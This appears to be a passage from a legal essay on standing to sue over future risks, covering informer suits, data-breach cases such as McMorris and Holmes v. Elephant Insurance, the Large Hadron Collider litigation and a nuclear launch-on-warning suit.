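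Scalia called the long history of such suits "well nigh conclusive" on standing. English statutes were offering informers a share of penalties by 1331, and the First Congress passed a considerable number of similar laws, which paid informers who had lost nothing themselves. (Stevens lost anyway, because the Court read the Act as not allowing private suits against states.) This history is awkward for Kavanaugh, who wrote in *TransUnion* that before the twentieth century Congress rarely let people sue without a concrete harm of their own.

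Several of those early laws also let informers sue over conduct that took no money from the government, such as failing to file a census return or trading with Indian tribes without a license. This suggests that Congress could assign the government's interest in having its laws obeyed as well as its financial claims. In 2010 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, accepted that reasoning and let Raymond Stauffer, a patent lawyer, sue Brooks Brothers for selling bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s. He did not have to show that the markings had harmed anyone. Congress abolished that type of suit the following year, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the theory. If the theory is correct, Congress could set a penalty for breaking a safety rule and give a share to whoever sues, and that person would not have to prove that an accident was likely.

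The greater threat to such a law would come from Article II, which gives executive power to the President and governs the appointment of federal officers. Scalia expressly left that question open. In 2024 a trial judge in Florida became the first to strike down the False Claims Act's private suits under Article II. Miller Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* traces her position to concerns that Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett had raised. The Eleventh Circuit reversed her on September 1, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, holding that relators do not violate the rules on appointments. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* adds that the court sent the defendants' other constitutional arguments back to the trial court, and that similar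 challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits.

A relator's suit also depends on the government's willingness to let it continue. Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, sued under the Act over the scientific integrity of the trials. The government first declined to take part, then intervened to have the case dismissed, arguing that it lacked merit and conflicted with federal health policy. Judge Don Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, upheld the dismissal in November 2026 over her objection, because the claims "remain the Government's to control".

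## The data-breach cases and exposure to identity theft

Federal judges probably face the question of future harm most often in suits over stolen data. In these cases, a hacker copies the records of a hospital, shop or insurer, which then writes to everyone in the files, often offering a year of free credit monitoring. Some of those people sue. Most of them have lost no money, but they fear that a criminal will borrow in their names, claim their tax refunds or charge their cards. They want the company to compensate them for that risk and for the trouble of guarding against it.

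The hacker is rarely a defendant and is usually unidentified, so the injury depends on a stranger's choices, as it did in *Clapper*. But many judges have been more willing to speculate about a thief's intentions than the Supreme Court was to speculate about what the NSA would do.

### Two missing laptops

In 2008 a thief stole a Starbucks laptop that held the unencrypted names, addresses and Social Security numbers of about 97,000 employees. Two months later, someone tried to open an account with one employee's number. In *Krottner v. Starbucks Corp.* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that the employees faced a credible threat of harm and could sue.

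In February 2013 a laptop disappeared from a veterans' hospital in Columbia, South Carolina. It contained the names, birth dates and last four digits of the Social Security numbers of about 7,400 patients. The next year, the hospital discovered that four boxes of pathology reports were also missing. Patients sued over both losses, and in *Beck v. McDonald* (2017) the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, held that none of them had standing.

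The cases differed mainly in the evidence of misuse. The attempt to open an account suggested that somebody had read the Starbucks files and was willing to use them. In the laptop case, the veterans' lawyers had extensive access to the hospital's evidence and found no sign that anyone had opened the files or that the thief had wanted the data. Judge Albert Diaz wrote that the veterans' fears became more speculative as time passed without any fraud.

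The veterans also claimed that 33% of the people affected would become victims of identity theft. Diaz replied that even if this was true, more than 66% would suffer no harm, so the figure fell "far short" of a substantial risk.

This reasoning is hard to defend. If a claim fails because most people will escape harm, a substantial risk has to exceed 50%, and the Supreme Court has never said so. A one-third risk among 7,400 patients means about 2,400 victims. That risk, which the court rejected as too low, was also about 66,000 times the 1 in 200,000 risk of skin cancer that the D.C. Circuit accepted in the methyl bromide case. Severity explains part of the gap. Diaz noted that courts are less demanding in environmental cases because money often cannot repair the damage, whereas it can usually compensate a fraud victim fully. On that view, plaintiffs who fear irreparable harm should need to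 show a lower probability.

Diaz could have rejected the 33% figure more simply, because it did not measure each veteran's risk. In their appeal, the veterans described it as the share of health-related breaches that lead to identity theft. A breach counts toward that share even if only one patient in thousands has their identity stolen, so each veteran's risk was probably far below 33%. Instead, Diaz assumed that the figure was right and held that it was too low for standing. That holding later bound his court to a minimum that the case had not required it to set.

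### What a thief wants

A hacker's motive is easier to infer than a burglar's because the data is the only thing to steal. In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus Group* (2015), hackers had potentially exposed about 350,000 payment cards belonging to a department store's customers, and the store knew of fraudulent charges on 9,200 of them. The Seventh Circuit inferred that the hackers broke into the store's database to misuse the customers' data, and it let the customers sue.

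The Seventh Circuit found standing in the Neiman Marcus case, where the known fraud affected only 2.6% of the cards. Two years later, the Fourth Circuit held that an alleged 33% rate of identity theft was not enough. More fraud might have followed at Neiman Marcus, but the judges evidently looked at whether the facts showed a criminal who meant to use the data rather than comparing percentages.

The two courts also disagreed about whether an offer of free credit monitoring is evidence of risk. The Seventh Circuit thought the store would not have offered it if the risk were negligible. Diaz refused to draw that inference because it would discourage companies from helping their customers. He seems right to refuse, since such an offer costs little and placates angry customers, which makes it weak evidence of how likely fraud is.

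Even when hackers caused a breach, courts disagreed about how much they could infer from it. In *Reilly v. Ceridian Corp.* (2011), a hacker had penetrated a payroll company's firewall, but nobody knew whether the hacker had read, copied or understood the files. The Third Circuit dismissed the suit. In *Attias v. CareFirst, Inc.* (2017), the D.C. Circuit allowed customers of a health insurer to sue after hackers took names and insurance numbers. Fenwick's *The DC Circuit Opens the Door to Data Breach Plaintiffs* stresses that the case was at the pleading stage, where the customers needed only plausible allegations. Their allegations were also stronger than those in *Reilly* because they included an actual theft.

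Claims over stolen payment card data are often weak, because a card number alone rarely lets a thief open a new account and the owner can cancel the card. In *In re SuperValu, Inc.* (2017), sixteen customers sued over card data stolen from grocery stores. The Eighth Circuit held that only the one who had found a fraudulent charge had standing. It relied on a 2007 Government Accountability Office report, which found that most of the breaches studied had not led to detected identity theft. The Seventh Circuit had cited the same report in the department-store case as evidence that thieves may hold data for a year or more before using it. Both statements can be true, so an early absence of fraud is weak evidence of safety.

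In *Tsao v. Captiva MVP Restaurant Partners* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that a restaurant customer who canceled his cards after a data breach lacked standing. BCLP's *Eleventh Circuit Finds No Article III Standing in Data Breach Class Action* (2021) explains that canceling the cards had practically eliminated the risk of fraud on them, and that the thieves had not taken Social Security or driver's license numbers. Tsao's precaution therefore weakened his case, and under *Clapper* the inconvenience of canceling could not substitute for a risk of harm.

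### The misdirected spreadsheet

Lawyers commonly described these decisions as a split among the appeals courts. The Second Circuit disagreed in *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Assocs., LLC* (2021). Judge Richard Sullivan pointed out that none of the appeals courts had held that a risk of identity theft could never be enough, even when they dismissed particular plaintiffs. From their decisions he drew three factors for a court to consider:

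1. Whether someone exposed the data in a targeted attempt to obtain it.
2. Whether anyone has already misused any of the data, even if the plaintiffs themselves have not suffered identity theft or fraud.
3. Whether the data is so sensitive that its exposure creates a high risk of identity theft or fraud.

Sullivan put most weight on a targeted attack, but wrote that no factor was necessary or enough alone and that courts could consider others.

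The case shows how the factors work. Carlos Lopez & Associates provides mental health services to veterans and their families. In June 2018 an employee accidentally emailed about 65 colleagues a spreadsheet listing the Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of about 130 current and former staff. Devonne McMorris and two others sued, and the company agreed to settle. The trial judge then raised standing himself, refused to approve the settlement and dismissed the case.

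The data was highly sensitive, which favored McMorris. But nobody had targeted it, and she did not allege that anyone had misused it. For her to suffer identity theft, a colleague would have to use the spreadsheet criminally or leak it to someone who would. The Second Circuit held that sensitivity alone could not make up for these weaknesses and affirmed the dismissal. Her lawyers told the appeals court, but had never told the trial judge, that at least six employees had downloaded the file and one had forwarded it to a personal address.

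McMorris would probably have had standing, even without any reported fraud, if a hacker had broken in to copy the same spreadsheet, but probably not if the hacker had copied only phone numbers and job titles. She would also have had a much better case if someone had taken out a loan in a coworker's name soon after the email, even though the data was disclosed by mistake.

The factors are useful because a plaintiff can often describe them before anyone has calculated the risk. They are rough evidence of a criminal's intent and opportunity. However, they do not set a minimum level of risk, and they depend on long experience of what thieves do with stolen records.

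### After *TransUnion*

Two months later, the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that a risk of future harm cannot by itself support a claim for damages. Most data-breach plaintiffs want damages, and an injunction would do little for them. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, held that an order to improve a pharmacy's security would not stop criminals from misusing records they already had. If the risk could support only an injunction, the plaintiffs would therefore have no remedy until someone defrauded them.

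The appeals courts avoided this result by using the exception Justice Kavanaugh had left for a separate, present harm. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm Inc.* (2022), a criminal gang stole a drug-research company's employee records, including Social Security numbers and bank details, and posted them online after a ransom demand. Jennifer Clemens, a former employee, paid for credit monitoring and said the breach had distressed her. The Third Circuit held that a person facing a substantial risk of identity theft can seek damages if the risk has caused her distress or made her spend money on precautions. Eleven years earlier, the same court had dismissed the payroll case, in which nobody knew whether the hacker had taken anything.

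In a case about a pharmacy's data breach, the First Circuit let two patients sue. Someone had already misused Alexsis Webb's data to file a false tax return in her name. Marsclette Charley had not found any fraud but had spent hours dealing with the breach. The court held that lost time can also be a concrete injury, at least when the plaintiff would otherwise have put it to profitable use.

These decisions are compatible with *Clapper*, under which courts disregard the cost of precautions only when the harm they guard against is too speculative. But oddly, if two people's Social Security numbers are in the same stolen file, the one who buys a month of credit monitoring can claim damages, while the one who throws away the company's letter may have nothing to claim. Since almost everyone who sues has at least checked a bank statement, *TransUnion* has probably changed what lawyers put in their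 complaints more than it has changed who has standing. The risk must still be substantial, and standing usually depends on whether it is.

In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan Companies* (2023), the Second Circuit recognized the exposure of personal data as another present injury. Hackers had obtained the name and Social Security number of Nancy Bohnak, a former employee of the insurance broker. The court compared this exposure to the public disclosure of private facts, a traditional wrong named in *TransUnion*. It also counted her lost time and expenses as injuries. Under the *McMorris* factors, the risk of fraud was imminent because the hack was targeted and her Social Security number was stolen, although she did not allege that anyone had misused the data.

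### Driver's license numbers on the dark web

The insurer Elephant had an online quote form that filled in a person's driver's license number when somebody entered details such as the person's name, address and birth date. In 2022 hackers obtained the license numbers of nearly 3 million people, allegedly by exploiting this feature. Four of those people sued. Jaime Cardenas and Christopher Holmes had found their numbers on the dark web, hidden sites where criminals trade stolen data, but Trinity Bias and Robert Shaw had not.

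In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that only Cardenas and Holmes could sue, and only for damages. Judge Julius Richardson wrote that they had already suffered a concrete injury because information they had good reason to control had become accessible to many people. Cardenas's number was for sale rather than free to view, but Richardson reasoned that information can be public even if people have to pay for it, as with newspapers. The hackers had apparently kept Bias's and Shaw's numbers to themselves, which he regarded as a different kind of harm from publicity.

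Elephant objected that it had disclosed nothing and was itself a victim. Richardson answered that *TransUnion* requires a similar harm, not the same legal elements. A person locked in a closet suffers the same confinement whether someone locked the door by accident or on purpose, although usually only someone who did it on purpose is liable for false imprisonment.

Richardson disagreed more directly with the Seventh Circuit, which had dismissed a nearly identical case in 2023 because it considered a license number neutral rather than embarrassing. He pointed out that the traditional rule also protects income tax returns. The Seventh Circuit had also seemed to accept that publishing Social Security numbers would count as an injury, he noted, though they are no more embarrassing than license numbers. Lawfare describes the ruling as a break from other circuits, but Richardson said he was joining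 the First, Second and Third.

None of the four plaintiffs could sue over future fraud. Bias and Shaw argued that the hackers had already posted other people's numbers and might post theirs next. Judge Richardson replied that the company in *TransUnion* had also sent out some people's reports, which did not make the risk imminent for the rest. His reading is hard to reconcile with the *McMorris* factors, under which misuse of some of the data supports standing for everyone whose data was taken.

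For Cardenas and Holmes, he said a criminal would still have to acquire the license number, find enough other information to impersonate its owner, and do both before the number changed. He treated the 33% in the stolen-laptop case as a minimum and said the true threshold was presumably "a good bit higher". If the three steps were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 69% for the combined chance to reach 33%, and the plaintiffs had offered no figures.

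Richardson criticized other appeals courts for not tracing these steps, and thought many of them were applying the "reasonable probability" standard that Justice Breyer had urged in his *Clapper* dissent. He conceded that the plaintiffs might have won in those courts. In a footnote, he suggested, without deciding, that the 33% minimum might not apply outside data breaches, because "substantial risk" might depend on the size of the harm as well as its probability. If his court adopts that view, a plaintiff facing a catastrophe would not have to meet the minimum that judges set for credit fraud.

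Richardson's treatment of publication relies on some of the risk he excluded. The plaintiffs had good reason to keep their license numbers private mainly because criminals can use them to open accounts, apply for loans and claim unemployment benefits. He used the possibility of fraud to explain why publication was harmful, but he did not require the plaintiffs to show that fraud was likely.

In some cases, the rule also bases standing on a fact that is a poor guide to risk. A hacker who keeps the numbers may be planning to use them, while a seller may never find a buyer. Yet only people whose numbers are for sale can sue, and only if they or their lawyers search criminal markets and find them. The Eleventh Circuit applies a similar test. Cahoy (2023) reports in *Eleventh Circuit Holds Having Payment Information Posted to Dark Web Establishes Standing* that the court counted the sale of card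 data as misuse. Maatman, Bjork and Garippo (2026) report in *Georgia Federal Court Holds That to Establish Article III Standing to Sue* that in April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a suit by a user of Bitcoin Depot's cryptocurrency machines who had not described any specific misuse.

Bias and Shaw also relied on their distress and the time they had spent checking their accounts. Richardson assumed that both could be concrete but held that neither gives a plaintiff standing unless the danger that prompted it is imminent. He reasoned that people can choose to spend time as easily as money, and that claims of distress are hard to disprove. The request for better security failed for the same reason as Adolph Lyons's request for an order against chokeholds, since nothing showed that hackers would attack Elephant again and take these four people's data.

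Elephant asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, but the parties settled. Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026) reports that the Court dismissed the petition that May, leaving the ruling in place.

### Disclosure to a few people

In 2026 the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Black v. IEC Group, Inc.*, a case much like McMorris's. An employee of AmeriBen, which administers health plans, had accidentally emailed other plan members a spreadsheet showing patients' names, medical providers, dates of treatment and amounts billed. The court let the patients sue without alleging identity theft or financial loss.

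The patients won because they relied on the disclosure itself. Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer (2026) explain in *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing* that the judges compared the disclosure to breach of confidence and breach of contract, since AmeriBen had allegedly promised to protect the information. The judges also gave weight to the federal health-privacy law, although it does not let patients sue. McMorris's claim rested instead on the risk of identity theft, even though the spreadsheet in her case was more useful to a thief because it contained Social Security numbers.

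A breach of confidence does not require publicity, so this approach could help people like Bias and Shaw whose data has reached only a few strangers. It would help people less if they had never dealt with the company. Elephant's database, for example, included motor vehicle records of people who were not its customers and to whom it had made no promise. Elbert and colleagues add that the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a plaintiff can sue when an intruder entered a system but nobody can show that the intruder viewed or took the plaintiff's data. California's own Supreme Court, however, ruled in May 2026 that people can sue over breaches of medical records without proving who viewed them, as California Courts Newsroom's *No need to prove health info seen to sue over data breach* (2026) reports.

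The Ninth Circuit has accepted some claims over private information, but in *Kisil v. Illuminate Education, Inc* (2025), a non-precedential decision, it ruled against parents whose children's school records had been hacked. The breach affected more than 3 million children and potentially exposed grades and special-education details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illuminate Education Defeats Appeal Over Breach of Student Data* (2025), but no Social Security numbers. More than three years had passed without any fraud, and nobody had released the information.

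### Proving where the fraud came from

A plaintiff who waits for the harm to occur must still trace it to one company's breach. In 2026 the First Circuit dismissed a suit by a woman who blamed a breach for a fraudulent cellphone account. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) explains that she had not alleged that she was careful with her own information, or shown that the stolen data was the kind needed to open such an account.

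Trial judges are making similar demands. In August 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a suit over an attack on the health technology company Healthcare Interactive. Six of the 17 named plaintiffs had described specific harms, but none had adequately connected them to the breach or to data the company held, according to Mealey's *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (2026). Also in Maryland, the sportswear company Under Armour failed to win dismissal of a suit over a breach that allegedly affected more than 72 million people. Those plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that the breach caused harm such as identity theft, according to Law360's *Under Armour Can't Duck Suit Alleging Massive Data Breach*.

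A Social Security number may be in several stolen databases by the time a thief uses it. The more companies lose the same number, the harder it is to trace the misuse to any one of them, even though each has added to the risk. Michael Buckley, the pipefitter exposed to asbestos, would have had similar trouble tracing a lung cancer to its cause.

### Risk and anxiety as harms

Law professors Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argue in *Risk and Anxiety* (2018) that courts should accept the risk of fraud and the anxiety it causes as harms in themselves. They say courts struggle with data-breach harms because these harms are intangible, concern the future and affect many people slightly. They also say courts already recognize such injuries in other areas of law and could use those precedents to assess risk and anxiety consistently. TeachPrivacy's *Risk and Anxiety Theory of Data Breach Harms*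 (2018), Solove's summary of the article, contrasts other fields with judges who find risk too hard to measure.

Ordinary behavior supports part of their argument. A buyer would pay less for a house if burglars had copies of the keys, even if nobody had broken in, and insurers routinely price risk. Legal precedent is more mixed. Many states compensate a patient whose doctor carelessly reduced her chance of survival, but usually only after she has died or her condition has worsened. In the 1997 asbestos case, the Supreme Court refused to compensate a healthy worker for his fear of cancer.

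Solove and Citron have a stronger argument because fraud is hard to trace to a particular breach. If hackers steal 100,000 people's records from a company and each person has a 5% chance of losing $1,000, the expected loss is $50 a person, or $5 million altogether. About 5,000 people will eventually lose $1,000 each. If courts make them wait until then to sue, and only one in ten can prove which breach was responsible, the company will pay $500,000 for $5 million of harm. Making it pay for the risk at the time of the breach would give it more reason to protect the data.

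But paying everyone $50 would leave the 5,000 actual victims far short of their losses, and they might be unable to sue again over the same breach. A fund that paid for credit monitoring and later reimbursed losses from fraud would serve them better. It would also be closer to the limited payments for medical checkups that some state courts have ordered after exposure to toxic chemicals.

The usual objection is that nearly everyone could sue. This is hardly an exaggeration, since hackers obtained data on nearly 150 million Americans from one credit bureau, Equifax, in 2017. Richardson thought that accepting time or distress alone would "gut the law of standing" by letting any plaintiff create a case at will. The number of victims is not a good reason to reject a claim, since Justice Kennedy wrote in *Lujan* that even a widely shared injury can be personal. Richardson's concern about proof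 is more serious, because a company can check whether someone's number is for sale but can seldom disprove that she has been worrying about it.

*TransUnion* left open whether anxiety about future harm can support standing, and the appeals courts have taken different approaches. The Third Circuit accepts anxiety when the risk of identity theft is substantial. The Fourth Circuit has assumed without deciding that anxiety can count, but it requires a much higher probability of identity theft. A court could limit suits based on anxiety by asking whether a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position would be worried, using the *McMorris* factors to help it decide.

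## Suits over nuclear war, reactors and the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop a physics experiment that they thought might destroy the Earth. Judges know roughly what criminals do with stolen records because so many have been stolen, but the judge in Hawaii had no comparable experience to draw on. The size of the feared harm did not help Sancho and Wagner, although the Fourth Circuit has since suggested that plaintiffs who fear a larger harm than credit fraud might not have to show as high a probability.

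The experiment was the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring of superconducting magnets under the border between France and Switzerland. It collides two beams of subatomic particles so that physicists can study the debris. CERN, a laboratory with 20 European member states at the time, built and runs it.

Sancho and Wagner, who had no lawyer, described three ways the collisions might end the world. They might produce a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet. They might produce a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same. Or they might produce a magnetic monopole, a particle with a single magnetic pole, and start a runaway reaction in ordinary atoms. The complaint acknowledged competing theories about what the collisions would do.

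### Nine percent of the cost

CERN never appeared in the case and disputed that the plaintiffs had properly delivered the complaint to it. The suit therefore depended on the claims against the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before it takes a "major" action that significantly affects the environment. The agencies had not prepared one.

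In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, Judge Helen Gillmor (2008) dismissed the case because the American role was too small to be a major federal action. U.S. agencies had contributed $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and an earlier court had found that funding 10% of a project was too little. The United States also had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council and no say in how CERN ran the collider. The agencies had budgeted more money for its operation, but Gillmor would not count funds they had not yet spent.

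Gillmor did not reach the government's separate argument that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so she did not decide whether a risk to the planet is an injury. Her reasoning did not depend on how serious the alleged danger was. She called the dispute "of concern to more than just the physicists" but thought it belonged in politics. For that point she quoted *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), in which residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant wanted regulators to consider how the fear of another accident would affect them. The Supreme Court had ruled against the residents, reasoning that the risk of an accident is not itself an effect on the physical environment.

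Sancho and Wagner would have gained little by winning. As Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* explains, the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so the agencies could have written their statement and carried on. Legal Planet also says the publicity around the doomsday predictions, including the lawsuit, forced CERN to prepare a more thorough safety report. If so, the plaintiffs got much of what the Act could have given them, even though they won nothing in court.

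### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) is a three-page memorandum that does not count as precedent. By the time the judges issued it, the collider had been smashing protons together for months. They affirmed the dismissal on a ground that Gillmor had not reached, holding that Wagner lacked standing. (They saw no need to decide whether Sancho was a party to the appeal.)

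The judges found that Wagner failed every part of the test for standing. He had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury in fact. The destruction of the Earth would not be traceable to the missing impact statement, because CERN, not the United States, controlled the collider. And since CERN was not a party, no order against the agencies would stop the experiments.

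The points about control are persuasive. In *Lujan*, four justices doubted that an American agency could stop a Sri Lankan project by withdrawing less than a tenth of the money. In the collider suit, the agencies had already spent their construction money, and the parts were in Geneva. Courts relax the redressability rules for people who claim a procedural right, such as the right to an impact statement, and they did so for Massachusetts in its climate suit. But an impact statement can hardly help if the agency has no control over the dangerous activity.

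The judges gave much less support for their ruling on injury. They wrote that an injury requires "some credible threat of harm" but did not explain why this threat was not credible. They did not discuss CERN's safety report, estimate a probability, or consider whether a greater harm should lower the probability a plaintiff must show, as the Second Circuit had in the mad cow case. Later the same year, the Ninth Circuit found a credible threat in the theft of a Starbucks laptop. The difference is easy to defend, since thieves often commit fraud and no laboratory has ever caused a disaster of the kind alleged. But a plaintiff with solid evidence of a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe could not tell from the memorandum whether he had standing.

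### Cosmic rays and white dwarfs

CERN's safety panel concluded in 2008 that there was "no basis for any concerns" about new particles from the collider. It argued mainly that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Some of these collisions release more energy than the collider can. If they could produce something that destroys planets, they would have done so long ago.

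This argument was incomplete for black holes, because one created by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while two beams meeting head-on might create one slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs, burned-out stars dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes lasted and grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have consumed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. Physicists also expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once.

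In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson pointed out that the reassurances had kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but by 2001 some theorists thought the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then relied on the argument that any such black hole would evaporate, until a leading theorist questioned it in 2004. The next argument, based on white dwarfs, used eight stars and cited a single astronomy paper for five of them. Johnson probably makes too much of this history, because physicists still believed that black holes would evaporate. They added the white-dwarf argument to show that the collider would be safe even if they were wrong about evaporation.

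His better example is a 1999 safety review of a smaller collider on Long Island. On one set of assumptions, the review put the risk of catastrophe at less than 1 in 5,000 and described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", though few people outside the laboratory would have found those odds comfortable. The review was revised after another physicist objected.

Frank Wilczek, who co-wrote that review, had helped to start the scare about strangelets. In 1999 Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether the Long Island machine could make black holes. Wilczek answered that it could not, but he mentioned strangelets as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he called a strangelet disaster implausible. Wagner included strangelets in his complaint nine years later.

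Wilczek and Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and the physicist Richard Wilson submitted a brief in Hawaii. Believing the plaintiffs had misread it as support, they submitted a second brief asking the appeals court to throw the case out. According to *But the World Might Explode*, a summary by the Atlantic Legal Foundation, which filed the second brief, they argued that all credible evidence contradicted Wagner's hypothesis and that the Long Island collider had run safely for ten years despite similar predictions. They also argued that his injury was neither particularized nor connected to the United States, and that withdrawing American money would not halt the project.

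The scientific objection is much stronger than the legal objections that Hawaii is too far from Geneva and that the harm is not personal to Wagner. A black hole that swallowed Geneva would also reach Hawaii, and Wagner's own death would be as personal to him as any other injury. The Ninth Circuit did not adopt either legal objection. Ten years of safe operation are weak evidence against a danger whose annual probability might be one in a million, so the physicists needed the evidence from cosmic rays.

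### What a judge would have had to decide

Johnson wrote his article partly to work out what a judge should do if such a suit got past the jurisdictional obstacles. The plaintiffs would ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the collider until trial. Under one common test, they would have to raise "serious questions" and show that the hardships tipped sharply in their favor. An injunction would idle thousands of people and delay important discoveries, but the plaintiffs would be alleging that everyone could die without one. The balance of hardships would therefore favor anyone who alleged the end of the world, and the judge would have to decide, perhaps within weeks, whether the physics raised a serious question.

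The Supreme Court had already made that test harder to meet. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over Navy sonar and whales, it held that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. That requirement protects experiments from fanciful suits, but read literally, it would also defeat a plaintiff who proved a 1% chance of human extinction.

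Expert witnesses would help less than usual because they had a personal stake in the outcome. Those who understood the physics generally had careers in the field, and those who thought the machine dangerous feared for their lives. Judges often ask whether an expert's theory is testable, but only the catastrophe Wagner predicted could confirm his, and a year of safe operation would not prove that the next year would be safe. They also ask whether other scientists accept the theory. That factor strongly favors CERN, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that particle physicists had misjudged the risk of their own experiment. Johnson adds that everyone who wrote the two main safety papers on black holes had a connection to CERN, which would cause a scandal at a drug company.

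Multiplying the probability of harm by its size does not settle the matter either. If the loss is infinite, the expected loss is zero when the probability is zero, but infinite when the probability is one in a trillion. Giddings and Mangano had written that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could reasonably mean either probability.

Putting a finite price on extinction avoids an infinite expected loss, but the result then depends on guesses. Richard Posner, the judge in the flood-plain case, did this for the Long Island collider in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He valued extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed an annual risk of 1 in 10 million over ten years, which gave an expected loss of $500 million. He estimated that the research was worth $400 million more than it cost, leaving a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised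 the assumed value of the research from $250 million to $350 million a year, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. Under Posner's own values, the collider is worth running only if the total risk is below about 1 in 1.25 million, and nobody could say whether it was.

A safety estimate may also be wrong because the argument behind it is wrong. Johnson takes this point from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, researchers at Oxford. If *A* means that the argument is sound and *X* is the disaster, then

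P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety argument, if sound, implies a one in a billion risk of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a fatal flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the official figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The 1 in 10,000 estimate is the weakest part of this calculation, because a flaw in the safety argument does not make the activity dangerous, and a judge would still have to estimate how dangerous it was.

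Johnson proposes that judges examine the scientists as well as the science. They could ask how new the theory is, how often similar work contains errors, whether anyone independent has checked it, and how dissent affects scientists' careers. Judges are good at this kind of inquiry, and they would have documents and sworn testimony that no outside critic has. But the inquiry would mainly help a judge decide how much to trust CERN's assurances, and a biased panel can still be right. Johnson found the preliminary signs "unpromising for CERN" but took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider.

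A judge who wrongly refused an injunction would also have no chance to correct the mistake. In *Fletcher v. Bealey*, the English case about chemical waste, the paper manufacturer could return to court if the danger grew, and most plaintiffs who are refused an injunction can claim damages later. Johnson cites *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946) to show that courts will sometimes act on a small chance of deaths. A railroad wanted to stop a Kentucky mine from removing the pillars of coal that supported a mountainside above its tracks. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The Sixth Circuit reversed, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

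That sentence would have helped Wagner, but the railroad had a much more ordinary case. It owned the tracks below, and the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip. Only the chance that people would also die was small.

### Launch on warning

Clifford Johnson, a Californian who said he had expertise in computers, sued the Secretary of Defense in the 1980s over a nuclear policy called "launch on warning". Under this policy, he said, the United States might fire its missiles when its sensors reported a Soviet attack, before any Soviet warhead had exploded. He argued that error-prone computers could therefore start a nuclear war by mistake. He also argued that the policy threatened his life and property without due process and took decisions about war away from Congress and the President.

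The trial judge dismissed the suit as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. In *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), Judge Robert Beezer, writing for the Ninth Circuit, affirmed the dismissal for lack of standing instead. He wrote that any inferences about the effects of the nation's nuclear strategy were "at best, speculative". Johnson's knowledge of computers was irrelevant because he needed a personal stake in the case, not professional insight into the problem. Beezer cited *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), in which the Supreme Court had held that a longstanding interest in a problem does not give a group standing, even if the group is well qualified.

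The ruling is correct that a computer specialist's expertise does not make the injury more particular to him, since a nuclear war would harm him no more than anyone else. Expertise could still help show that the danger is real, which is a separate question. Any plaintiff could use expert testimony about how often warning systems fail. Beezer did not consider whether such evidence could have made the threat less speculative. A judge cited his decision in 2025 when dismissing *Hunt v. OpenAI*, the Hawaii suit over AI.

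Beezer also called the injury a "generalized grievance" because everyone shared it. This reason looks weaker now than it did in 1988, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *Akins* that a widely shared harm can still support standing. Clifford Johnson's main problem today would be that nuclear war is uncertain.

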